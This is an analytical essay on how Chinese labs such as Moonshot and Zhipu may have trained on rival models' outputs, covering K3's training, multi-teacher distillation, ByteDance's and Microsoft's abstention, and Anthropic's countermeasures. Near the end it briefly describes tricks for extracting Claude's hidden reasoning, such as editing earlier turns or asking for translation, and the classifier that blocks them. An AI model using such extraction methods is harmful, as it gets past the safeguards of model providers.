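K3 was close to the best closed models when it came out in July. Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth of 580 models on its general index, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, in the newsletter codepointer. The index scores below also come from codepointer, the CritPt scores from ArXivIQ's summary of the K3 technical report, and the rest from Moonshot's launch announcement.

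| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General index (Artificial Analysis) | 57.1 | 51.1 | 59.9 | 58.9 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.3 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| Long programming projects (FrontierSWE) | 81.2 | 67.3 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| Professional tasks (GDPval-AA v2, rating) | 1668 | 1514 | 1760 | 1748 |
| Hard academic questions (HLE, no tools) | 43.5 | – | 53.3 | 44.5 |
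| Research physics (CritPt) | 23.4 | – | – | 32.3 |

GDPval-AA ratings work like chess ratings, so a model rated $d$ points below another should win a fraction $1/(1+10^{d/400})$ of their comparisons. K3 should therefore win about 37% of its comparisons with Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 about 20%.

Moonshot acknowledges that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users will notice the difference. The company was also short of computing power. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after the launch. Even if copied answers are good for training, they do not provide the processors a lab needs to serve customers.

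Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. In November, *K2-Horizon* compared GLM-5.3 and K3 with newer closed models on finding known errors in mathematical papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the errors, GLM-5.3 found 51.5% and K3 found 48.8%. Together, the six open-weight models found 526 different errors, fewer than the 555 GPT-6 Astra found alone. The gap was smaller for the 47 most serious errors, of which GPT-6 Astra found 45, GLM-5.3 found 42 and K3 found 32.

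The gap also depends on the task, so open-weight models can be level with the frontier at one kind of work and far behind at another. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested models on computer-security work that ends with writing a rule to detect an attack. On every measure, the best open-weight and best closed models scored within 0.04 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, although the typical closed model was usually ahead of the typical open-weight one.

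### Pretraining a larger base

K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses 104.2 billion of them for each token, almost three times as many as DeepSeek's V3-Base uses. The previous model, Kimi K2, had 1.04 trillion and used 32.6 billion per token.

According to genaiassembling's summary of the technical report, Moonshot built such a large model because open developers had made rapid progress in post-training, but most were still working with base models of around a trillion parameters. Moonshot expected that if they kept applying similar methods to similar bases, their models would become more alike and fall further behind the best closed ones. So it did not expect better post-training alone to be enough, and post-training is the stage in which copied answers are most useful.

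The technical report's abstract puts K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times K2's, which roughly means that K2 would need 2.5 times as much computing to do as well. Moonshot attributes this to the model's design and to better training and data recipes. In three-quarters of K3's attention layers, the model keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of comparing each token with every token before it. This makes it practical to handle a million tokens at once. K3 also divides much of each layer into 896 small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only 16 of them.

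That arrangement reduces computation but causes engineering problems. The experts sit on many different processors, which can spend much of their time waiting for data, so Moonshot compresses what it sends from 7,168 numbers per token to 3,584. If too many tokens go to the same few experts, their processors hold up all the others, so Moonshot also had to develop a new way to balance the load.

Moonshot borrowed some of the design from DeepSeek's published work, including a way to compress the model's memory of earlier text and the basic approach to balancing the experts. This is also copying, in a sense, but it requires engineers who can understand a paper, improve on the idea and make it work in a much larger model.

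Zhipu built GLM-5.2 on GLM-5, which it pretrained on 27 trillion tokens, according to the technical report *GLM-5* (2026). *K2-Horizon* lists GLM-5.3 as using 40 billion parameters for each token, and SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* quotes Zhipu as saying that GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 have the same base model. The usual rule of thumb gives

$$6 \times (40\times10^{9}) \times (27\times10^{12}) \approx 6.5\times10^{24}$$

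operations. On the assumptions used earlier for K2-V2, this would take about 4.5 million GPU-hours and cost $9 million, before any experiments or failed runs. By contrast, even the higher token estimate for the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu comes to only about 0.3% of the pretraining text. A rival's model can help clean or rewrite some of that text, but a developer still has to find nearly all of it elsewhere.

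### Fine-tuning and the training environments

Copied answers enter directly at the stage after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning. Moonshot followed this stage with RL, then distillation from its own specialist models. Lambert says a fine-tuning set usually has around a million prompts with good answers, and he considers this stage and mid-training the places where copying is a key step. He also thinks copying explains why some Chinese models say they are Claude. A model trained to predict the next token picks up phrases that appear regularly in its examples, including the teacher's name.

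For RL, Moonshot needed places where a model could attempt real work and fail safely. Its system, AgentENV, runs small virtual machines, called sandboxes, in which the model can edit files, run code or change a database. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes during training and evaluation. AgentENV can save a sandbox's state in 133 milliseconds and restore it in 49, so a long task can stop and resume.

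*Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) describes how Moonshot produced the training signal. Software generated new tasks by combining topics from a knowledge graph. After each task, a program checked the final state of the machine, for example by running tests or looking in the database, without relying on the model's account of its work. The system also switched between sets of tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so that the model would not learn to work with only one.

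A rival's model can write tasks or grade answers that a program cannot easily check. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) openly describes Nvidia's use of a rival's model for grading. When Nvidia trained one specialist in science, mathematics and programming, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the science and mathematics answers, and test cases checked the code. But Nvidia's own model made the attempts. Another specialist, trained for long computer tasks, made 1,024 attempts for each update, 16 at each of 64 tasks. Each attempt could last up to two hours, so one update could use more than 2,000 hours of sandbox time.

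Lambert doubts that Chinese developers gain much from using the strongest closed models as graders, because grades are noisy and Fable would be too expensive to use at that scale. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used Claude's grades as rewards, but Lambert thinks the exchanges were so few that DeepSeek was probably experimenting or preparing to train its own grader. Anthropic later counted many more DeepSeek exchanges, but that count does not show how many were for grading.

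A lab's own model can also do some of the engineering. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's optimization of low-level GPU programs late in the project. This saves time for a company that already has a strong model, but it cannot help a newcomer build its first one.

### Merging specialists into one model

K3's last major training stage uses multi-teacher on-policy distillation. This method addresses a common problem in RL, where training a model to do one thing better often makes it worse at another. Xiaomi described the method in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* in January 2026. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* credits DeepSeek's V4 with proposing it first, but Xiaomi's report appears to be earlier.

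Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, give the fullest explanation. The developer first fine-tunes a base model on a broad set of examples. It then makes several copies and trains each one separately by RL in a single domain, such as mathematics or programming. These specialists become the teachers. The student starts from the same fine-tuned model and writes its own answers to prompts from all the domains. The software sends each answer to the specialist for that domain, which scores it token by token, as in on-policy distillation with a single teacher. If $q_d$ is the specialist's probability for domain $d$ and $p_\theta$ the student's, the token $y_t$ gets the score

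$$A_t = \log q_d(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The researchers limit scores to between −5 and +5 so that one surprising token cannot disrupt the training.

Ma and colleagues compared this with other ways of combining three specialists, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| How they trained the model | Maths (AIME 2026) | Exact instructions (IFBench) | Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | Share of specialists' gains kept |
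|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0% |
| A separate specialist for each domain | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 100% |
| One RL run on all the domains | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 94% |
| The same, with an outside maths teacher | 51.6 | 79.3 | 50.6 | 60% |

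The last column averages the three domains and includes two tests that the table leaves out. The fourth row is the closest to ordinary copying, because the student learned from finished answers. It did very well at following instructions, but in programming it kept only 65% of the specialist's gain, compared with 95% for multi-teacher distillation. This gap suggests how much a copier may miss on long tasks, and these students had an unusually suitable teacher, trained from the same starting point.

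In the last row, the researchers replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B, a larger model that was better at mathematics. The student ended up below its starting score on AIME 2026. With another version of the method, which compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and the student solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two models' output patterns. At the start of training, the student's probabilities differed about five times as much from Qwen3-235B's as from the original specialist's.

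An outside teacher may still work in some cases. Alibaba's Qwen team had earlier got good results from on-policy distillation after first training the student on a teacher's text, which probably made the two models more similar. Song and Zheng also describe a variant for teachers of different origins, which measures the change that further training made to a teacher's token scores and applies it to the student's. But this requires the teacher's scores from before and after that training, and a closed service like Claude does not provide even the finished model's scores on a customer's text.

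A closed model can still help indirectly. If its copied answers improve the fine-tuned model that every specialist starts from, the specialists may improve too. The fine-tuning data in Ma and colleagues' experiment included answers from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

For K3, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, covering general, agentic and coding work at three levels of reasoning effort. GLM-5.2 combines more than ten specialists, and merging them took about two days, according to dsebastien's *GLM-5.2*. But Zhipu had to train all the specialists first.

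The method does make a large project easier to organize. Each team can choose its own tasks and settings, and if one run fails, the others can continue. A company that struggles to coordinate hundreds of people might find this easier than one enormous RL run. It would still need a team that can do RL well in every domain.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the saving

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether copying and other shortcuts can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch concludes that training on a frontier model's outputs probably narrows the gap severalfold without closing it.

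Epoch offers three pieces of evidence and calls all of them weak. Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 reached scores on a science test that would otherwise have required several times more pretraining, and scores on a mathematics test that would have required at least a hundred times more. Olmo 3, which also learned from other models, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. The speed of OpenAI's "mini" models suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet they are often nearly as good. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

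The Olmo comparison measures a saving in training tokens, while the mini models save parameters, and neither converts neatly into a saving in computing. Epoch treats the sixfold figure for Olmo as an upper limit because other parts of the recipe also contributed. It gives less weight to the very large saving in mathematics because a student model can improve enormously at one skill and much less at everything else.

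If a developer has a tenth of its rival's computing power and copying makes that power $s$ times as effective, the rival's remaining advantage is a factor of $10/s$. That factor is 5 when $s$ is 2, about 3.3 when $s$ is 3, and still about 1.7 when $s$ is 6.

This calculation assumes that copying makes the developer's whole budget go further. Epoch notes that AI companies spend most of their research computing on experiments, which copied answers do not eliminate. If copying reduces a share $f$ of the necessary computing by a factor of $s$, the total saving is

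$$\frac{1}{1-f+f/s}$$

A threefold saving on half the budget is only a 1.5-fold saving overall, which shrinks a tenfold gap to about 6.7-fold. The leading companies can also train on their own earlier models' outputs, which further reduces a copier's relative advantage.

Epoch also cautions that abilities become harder to transfer as the student gets smaller, and that a student may do better on popular benchmarks than in ordinary use. It adds that the owners of the strongest models can keep them for themselves or for selected customers, and that the copier still needs its own environments and RL.

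This arithmetic can't be used to predict how far behind a developer will be in ability. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the training computing of OpenAI's o1, though the o1 figure is a guess, and R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics. Large improvements in method can therefore offset a tenfold gap in computing for a while. Moonshot's claimed 2.5-fold gain over K2 is about as large as the saving Epoch thinks copying might bring. The two figures may overlap, because better training data contributed to Moonshot's gain and some of that data could have come from other companies' models.

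Epoch's tenfold figure also does not include Moonshot, so it may overstate the shortage that K3's developers faced.

### Whether copying is becoming less important

Lambert thinks copying a stronger model's answers matters less than it used to. Before developers did much RL, supervised fine-tuning produced a larger share of the improvement over the base model, so good answers from a stronger model mattered more. Developers now do more RL, and multi-teacher distillation adds steps between the copied answers and the finished model. Strong open-weight models have also made closed services less necessary, since the strongest model is often not the best teacher available.

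Beren Millidge (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar argument on his blog. He says copied data is a good way to start a model reasoning, and most of the later gains come from RL on the model's own attempts. In his view, the hard parts are making varied tasks, grading them reliably and preventing the model from finding ways to cheat. Copied answers do little to solve these problems. R1-Zero shows that a developer can start without examples, although Millidge accepts that this is less efficient.

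He also disputes that American companies do something fundamentally different, since they pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to hire experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning. He thinks Chinese companies prefer to learn from American models because it is much cheaper, and that they could hire their own experts if they had to. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so he has experience of the practice and perhaps a reason to defend it.

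The published results support part of this. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, RL nearly doubled the score for following exact instructions and added 15 points in programming. But the larger MiMo-V2-Flash was already very good before its specialists' skills were added, solving 89.3% of AIME 2025 after fine-tuning and 94.1% at the end. Its programming score rose from 67.8% to 73.4%. These figures show that a small gain from RL can follow a lot of earlier work, some of which a developer could have copied, but not how much of the starting score came from pretraining and how much from the fine-tuning data.

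Copying is likely to help most when a developer enters a domain where its model almost always fails. Suppose the model succeeds at a type of programming task once in 1,000 attempts, and training on a rival's solutions raises that to one in 20. If each attempt takes two hours, the average sandbox time per success falls from 2,000 hours to 40. The developer can then switch to RL. Millidge's alternative is to have the model make many attempts and train on its few successes, but for long tasks this could take a very large amount of sandbox time.

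Lambert accepts the point and gives the example of CritPt, a set of physics problems. American companies are far ahead on it, so a competitor could collect prompts and a frontier model's answers as a first fine-tuning set. K3 was about nine points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on the test, so either Moonshot had not done this or it had not closed the gap. In September, Anthropic reported that Zhipu had tried to obtain cybersecurity work from Fable, which looks like the same strategy in another domain.

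K3 does best at programming and agentic work, the areas in which Anthropic says Moonshot collected Claude's answers. But Moonshot also trained specialists in those areas, so K3's strengths don't show how much copying contributed. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 did worse on benchmarks that were harder to prepare for. It argues that distilled models usually generalize poorly and that GLM-5.2 was almost certainly distilled heavily from Claude Opus. But heavy RL on tasks that resemble the benchmarks could produce the same pattern.

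GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and SemiAnalysis quotes Zhipu as attributing every gain to post-training. Anthropic counted Zhipu's exchanges with Claude in June and July, just before the release, so Claude's outputs may have contributed to the improvement. Zhipu also had two months to do more RL, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

The American agencies call copying the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. That is hard to reconcile with the work behind K3, for which Moonshot designed and pretrained a very large model, ran tens of millions of sandboxes and trained nine specialists. The agencies also say that Moonshot used Fable 5 for K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on either K3 or GLM-5.2. Anthropic's claim that copying significantly improves programming, reasoning and agentic work is easier to accept.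 It is compatible with the views of Lambert and Millidge, who both consider copied data useful but disagree that Chinese progress depends on it.

### Comparing exchanges with results

The amount a lab copies does not seem to determine how good its model is. Anthropic attributed far more exchanges to Alibaba than to Moonshot, and far more to Moonshot than to Zhipu. Yet Moonshot's K3 led the open models on the general index in July, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came first among the open models in *K2-Horizon*'s test of mathematical papers.

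The ranking is less clear than this suggests. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba introduced Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, an early version of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that the model trailed only Fable 5. If so, the company with the most recorded exchanges had the best Chinese model, at least for a time. Alibaba also invests in Moonshot, so the two are not entirely separate competitors.

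Three companies are too few to show much. If exchanges had no effect on quality, the companies' quality ranking would still match the order of their exchange counts one time in six. The counts are also incomplete and cover different periods, and some exchanges came too late to affect the models being compared.

The companies also differ in ways other than how much they copy. A company with weaker models may copy more because it has more to gain, which would make copying look useless or even harmful in a simple comparison. A large company may copy more because it trains more models. And once one developer publishes a model that has learned from Claude, others can train on that model's answers without sending requests to Anthropic.

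A comparison over time has similar problems. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, gives approximate scores on Epoch's general capabilities index. The best American model was about 26 points ahead of the best Chinese one in September 2023 and 3 points ahead when R1 came out in January 2025. The lead grew to about 9 points by November 2025 and was 5 points when SCSP later compared Fable 5 with K3. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the campaigns that Anthropic counted, although the agencies say that Chinese companies were already copying American models in late 2024. SCSP wants stronger protection against copying but cautions that these scores cannot separate the effect of copying from that of Chinese engineering.

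## ByteDance and Microsoft: developers said to have done without

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, reportedly forbade its AI researchers to train models on rivals' outputs. By August 2026, its language models had fallen behind those of smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of copying. Microsoft released a reasoning model in June 2026 and said the model had learned to reason without training on reasoning traces from any other developer's models.

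ByteDance and Microsoft are the closest comparison group for the accused companies, but the comparison is imperfect. ByteDance probably trained on OpenAI's answers in its first year of chatbot work, and Microsoft cannot be sure that it removed other models' text from its web data.

### Where the report about ByteDance came from

The Information, an American technology publication, first reported on 5 August 2026 that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had told a July meeting of Seed, the company's AI research team, that it would not use distillation to speed up its models, even if that left it behind Chinese rivals. Shopifreaks' *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming rules out distillation on its AI models* (2026) summarizes the report. The next day the state-backed outlet The Paper quoted Zhang to similar effect, citing its own sources in the company, according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder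 tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*.

The 2023 date comes from a third outlet, Guixinren, whose article Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarizes in English. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) and Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, both cite Pekingnology for that date. Three newsrooms have anonymous sources for Zhang's position, but the longer history comes only from Guixinren.

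Zhu Wenjia, a Seed executive, has since explained the decision under his own name. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* reports that he thinks distillation would be the easiest way to launch a strong model within a few months, and that the team decided against it after internal discussion.

The accounts disagree about Zhang's motive. Two employees told The Information that he wanted to avoid fresh scrutiny of TikTok in Washington, while Guixinren's sources gave TikTok "almost zero" weight. Pekingnology points out that the policy predates the political row over distillation, but TikTok was already in serious trouble in Washington in early 2023, so the timing does not settle the question.

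### What ByteDance ruled out

According to Pekingnology, some ByteDance engineers used text from OpenAI's API in 2023 for research on a smaller model. That April the company introduced checks on the use of the API, and the model team banned GPT-generated material from training data. ByteDance later sampled its own models' outputs and tested how closely they resembled GPT's, partly to find out whether its paid data labelers had secretly used ChatGPT to do their work.

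Researchers reopened the question at least three times. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some wanted to add answers from closed American models to Seed's own training data. Around the end of that year, American laboratories began large-scale use of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which export rules kept from ByteDance. Supporters of distillation argued that Seed could learn from a rival's outputs which approaches worked, instead of spending scarce computing on trying them all. The third argument followed Kimi K3, when the researchers proposed copying only open-weight models as a compromise. Zhang refused that too, although ByteDance could run these models on its own machines without false accounts and often with the licence holder's permission.

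ByteDance's 2023 order covered GPT's outputs, so saying that the company "banned distillation in 2023" is a little too broad. Seed did not adopt an explicit rule against distilling open-weight models such as K3 until after the July 2026 meeting. It still lets researchers train on outputs from ByteDance's own models. TechNode (2026) cautions that the original report did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation.

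### OpenAI's models in ByteDance's first chatbot

There is older evidence that ByteDance did copy. In late 2023 The Verge reported that it had used OpenAI's API at nearly every stage of building its own language model, including training. According to Ben's Bites, a newsletter that summarized the story, ByteDance had recently told the team building the model to stop using GPT-generated text, but the team was still secretly using the API to evaluate its model. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account. Fortune (2024) repeats The Verge's report that Doubao, the chatbot ByteDance released in 2023, used technology from ChatGPT.

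The Verge's story undermines any claim that ByteDance never copied, but it supports the claim that the company banned copying. The Verge was hardly trying to flatter ByteDance, and it reported an order to stop nearly three years before abstaining became good publicity. Guixinren describes a few engineers and an order in the spring, while The Verge describes a whole project and a much more recent order. The accounts may differ because the first order did not work.

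Stan calls ByteDance the one major Chinese laboratory that Anthropic has not accused. The American agencies did not name it in September either. This is at best weak evidence that ByteDance did not train on a stronger model's outputs, because Baidu and Tencent are missing from the same lists. Outsiders also could not tell if ByteDance had downloaded an open-weight model and trained on its answers.

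### How far ByteDance has fallen behind

Pekingnology notes that ByteDance's main language models have had little visibility on international leaderboards, which makes them hard for outsiders to judge. The best record of their progress is what the chief executive, Liang Rubo, has told staff. In January 2024 he said that the company had come late to generative AI, and that its technical reviews had not discussed GPT until 2023, five years after the first version. Sun (2026) reports that in January 2026 he placed ByteDance's foundation models in China's top tier. Caixin's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026) reports that by 6 August he was telling employees that the language models had fallen further behind the leading overseas ones. By then several smaller Chinese companies had also overtaken ByteDance.

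If ByteDance followed its rule throughout, the rule alone cannot explain why its position got worse in 2026. Its rivals may have gained more from copying that year, since most of the exchanges Anthropic counted took place between April and July. But Moonshot also pretrained a far larger model in that period and built the RL environments for it, which must account for some of ByteDance's lost ground.

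ByteDance can afford to build frontier AI. Media reports collected by Fortune put its revenue at $155 billion and its annual profit at $33 billion. According to Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development*, ByteDance set up Seed as a separate organization that reports directly to the founders and has its own rules on pay and performance reviews. Seed has more staff and computing power than Moonshot, yet Moonshot built the better language model.

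Liang considers ByteDance's video model, Seedance, to be at the technological frontier, and ByteDance reportedly trained version 2.0 on H20s, the weaker processors that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The company can therefore build a frontier video model under the same chip restrictions. ByteDance may be better at video, its main business, or the leaders in video may be easier to catch.

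People inside ByteDance attribute the gap in language models to the company's ban on copying, but they are not neutral. Researchers who argued against the ban and lost have a reason to blame it, and managers are more comfortable explaining the gap as a matter of principle.

Zhu supports the ban partly because he thinks distillation would deprive researchers of the feedback they need to get better at pretraining. In his view, adding trillions of tokens of good distilled data after pretraining would quickly improve a model, but would make it hard to tell whether the pretraining had been any good. He also expects future models to reason in internal numbers instead of readable text, which would leave less to copy. The first argument is plausible, but K3 counts against it if Moonshot copied as much as its accusers believe, because its researchers still made large improvements in pretraining.

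### Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1

Few companies could have copied OpenAI's models more easily than Microsoft, which sells access to them and had trained Orca on millions of their answers. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) instead describes a model trained from scratch, on the principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion for each token.

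After pretraining, Microsoft's researchers began RL from a model that, as far as they knew, had never seen a reasoning trace. DeepSeek had done the same with R1-Zero, and Microsoft borrowed DeepSeek's RL method, GRPO, and the wording of its first prompt. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. If between 5% and 80% of them succeeded, it made more, for a total of 128; otherwise, the software dropped the problem. The run therefore depended heavily on what the model had learned in pretraining, as R1-Zero's had.

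Microsoft did use distillation, but with its own models as teachers. When an RL run collapsed or a better base model became available, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on about a million successful traces from the earlier run, then resumed RL. They found that using many more traces brought little benefit and risked leaving the model too little room to explore. They also trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for agentic coding, and one for helpfulness and safety. They combined these by fine-tuning a single model on the specialists' outputs and finished with a short round of RL.

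| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 97.0% |
| AIME 2026 | 94.5% |
| Programming contests (LiveCodeBench v6) | 87.7% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 52.8% |

These are Microsoft's own measurements. The AIME 2026 score is the more reliable of the two mathematics results because Microsoft collected its web pages before that competition. K2-V2, which did learn from other developers' traces, scored 80.2% on AIME 2025, though it is an older and much smaller model.

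Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro and that professional raters preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks. It doesn't give the margin of that preference. Neither Claude model was Anthropic's best by that summer. Microsoft's model was strong for its size but somewhat behind the frontier.

### Removing other models' text from the web

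Microsoft's developers took several steps to keep AI-written text out of pretraining. They generated none themselves and used no public training datasets. They excluded Hugging Face, the website where developers publish many collections of reasoning traces. They scored web pages with their own detector of AI-written text, inspected the results by hand and removed whole sites that contained a lot of such text. When they used a language model to extract text from a page, it could keep or delete passages but not write any.

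Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) covers the later stages. It states that Microsoft used no publicly available general-purpose model to create text for "direct training", and that its own unreleased models wrote all the answers used in supervised fine-tuning. The developers used conversations from Microsoft's Copilot assistant as prompts, but did not train MAI-Thinking-1 to reproduce Copilot's replies. This matters because Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models.

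The word "direct" does not rule out indirect help. Microsoft used a small Qwen model from Alibaba to find near-duplicates and a larger one, Qwen3-30B, to judge which web pages about code were worth keeping. Filtering data with a model transfers far less from it than training on its outputs would, but it still affects what the new model learns.

Beren Millidge is "moderately sceptical" that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace, because people have posted them all over the internet. Microsoft collected web pages up to September 2025, eight months after R1 began showing its reasoning publicly. Removing whole sites misses traces that people pasted into otherwise human discussions. Research papers also print traces as examples, and Microsoft's PDFs run to December 2025. Microsoft's own paper has an appendix of MAI-Thinking-1's reasoning, which other companies' crawlers will presumably collect.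 For GitHub code, Microsoft lists filters for duplicates, junk folders and automatically generated files, but none for code that a programmer got from an AI assistant.

Even a good detector misses a lot of text at this scale. If 1% of the 30 trillion tokens in the main pretraining run had originally come from other models, and the filters caught 95% of it, 15 billion tokens would remain, more than three times the size of the set on which DeepSeek trained its distilled models. Both percentages are guesses, and only a small part of the remainder would be reasoning. But researchers have turned a base model into a reasoning model with as few as 20 traces, so even a small amount could have helped MAI-Thinking-1 get started.

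Stray traces are much less likely to account for the final scores, because the text would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. Microsoft's claim is best understood as meaning only that it did not deliberately train on another developer's answers. R1-Zero is better evidence that RL can start without such traces, because DeepSeek's web data ended before o1 or R1 existed.

### What it costs to abstain

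The usual rule of thumb gives the computing for MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining and mid-training as

$$6 \times (34.7\times10^{9}) \times (33.55\times10^{12}) \approx 7\times10^{24}$$

operations. At the 20% of peak speed that Microsoft AI reports, this would take about 20 days on its 8,192 processors. They were GB200s, from the Blackwell generation that ByteDance could not buy.

Microsoft also used a lot of computing on experiments. To compare two mixtures of training data, it trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each for about 20 trillion tokens. Together, those two runs took nearly four-fifths as much computing as the final training run. To build programming tasks for RL, its engineers narrowed 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub to 265,617 that worked reliably as exercises. Microsoft also paid outside firms for expert-written prompts and human ratings. A company that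 trains on a stronger model's outputs gets some of this with fewer resources.

Microsoft's result shows that a company with ample money, processors and engineers can build a strong reasoning model without deliberately copying a rival. It does not show how much copying would have saved, because nobody has trained the same base model on a rival's traces for comparison. ByteDance is a less certain case, but it also had the resources to do without copying. Neither case shows what a small or badly run developer could do, with or without copying.

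Abstaining may also come to require more computation. According to Yicai Global, Seed estimates that the leading overseas laboratories may pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them machine-written. Seed also estimates that getting 100 trillion usable tokens may mean generating 1,000 trillion. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so a model the size of Microsoft's would need about $7\times10^{25}$ operations to generate 1,000 trillion tokens, ten times what Microsoft used for pretraining. If ByteDance keeps its rule, its own models will have to generate all of those tokens.

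## Attempts to close the route

Training on a closed model's answers works only as long as the model's owner supplies them, knowingly or not. In 2026 both the owners and the American government tried to cut off the supply. Anthropic reported in October that new defences had reduced the data copiers collect from Claude by 90% to 99%. The government has done less. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October it had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, over distillation.

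The new defences probably make copying from Claude slower and more expensive. They do not stop anyone learning from open-weight models, so they matter more to a laboratory close to the frontier than to a newcomer.

### Protecting the reasoning

Providers hide or encrypt their models' reasoning traces because these are the most useful part of an answer to copy. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, the Chinese journalist 许 reports that a student model Anthropic trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%. Hiding the full traces therefore lowered the score by 8.6 points, but the student trained on summaries still solved most of the problems. The two scores do not show how much either student gained over its base model.

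Encryption alone did not keep the reasoning traces secret, because Claude must be able to read them when the customer's software sends them back with the next request. A copier could edit the earlier part of the conversation to get Claude to print them as ordinary text. OpenAI reported a similar weakness in its own service.

Anthropic describes the remedy in *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers. Its system now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before a piece of encrypted reasoning match those Claude had when it wrote the reasoning. If they don't, the system rejects the request, unless the developer has chosen to continue with the reasoning deleted. The check applies to every account on the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other recent models it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic found the most abuse among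 new accounts. Exempting older accounts presumably makes them more valuable to resellers.

On several models, only the account that produced the reasoning or a linked account can send it back. This makes it harder for a copier to resume conversations from a new account after Anthropic bans the old one. Older Claude models also cannot read the reasoning of newer ones, so a copier can't extract that reasoning by sending it to an older model with weaker safeguards.

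Anthropic also screens requests with a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. The classifier has caught people asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or to write it between particular tags. Users who keep trying get lower usage limits, and Anthropic resumed charging customers for blocked requests on 24 September. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

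A company can also withhold its best model. Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from the public between April and June 2026, partly because they were so good at getting past cybersecurity defences (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Withholding a model is the most reliable protection against copying, but the company gives up most of the income the model could earn.

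### What the October figures measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" for the 90% to 99% reduction in the reasoning tokens that copiers extract. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic that the rate of extraction is now "10 to 100 times lower" than before. The total would also appear to fall if some copiers have found a method that the classifier misses.

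Even a reduction of this size might leave a large campaign with enough to train on. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude were all steps in long programming tasks, they contained roughly 75 billion tokens of distinct text. A tenth of that is 7.5 billion, more than the 4.3 billion DeepSeek used to train its distilled models. A hundredth is 750 million, or about 140,000 examples as long as DeepSeek's. These figures are overestimates, because only part of the text would be reasoning.

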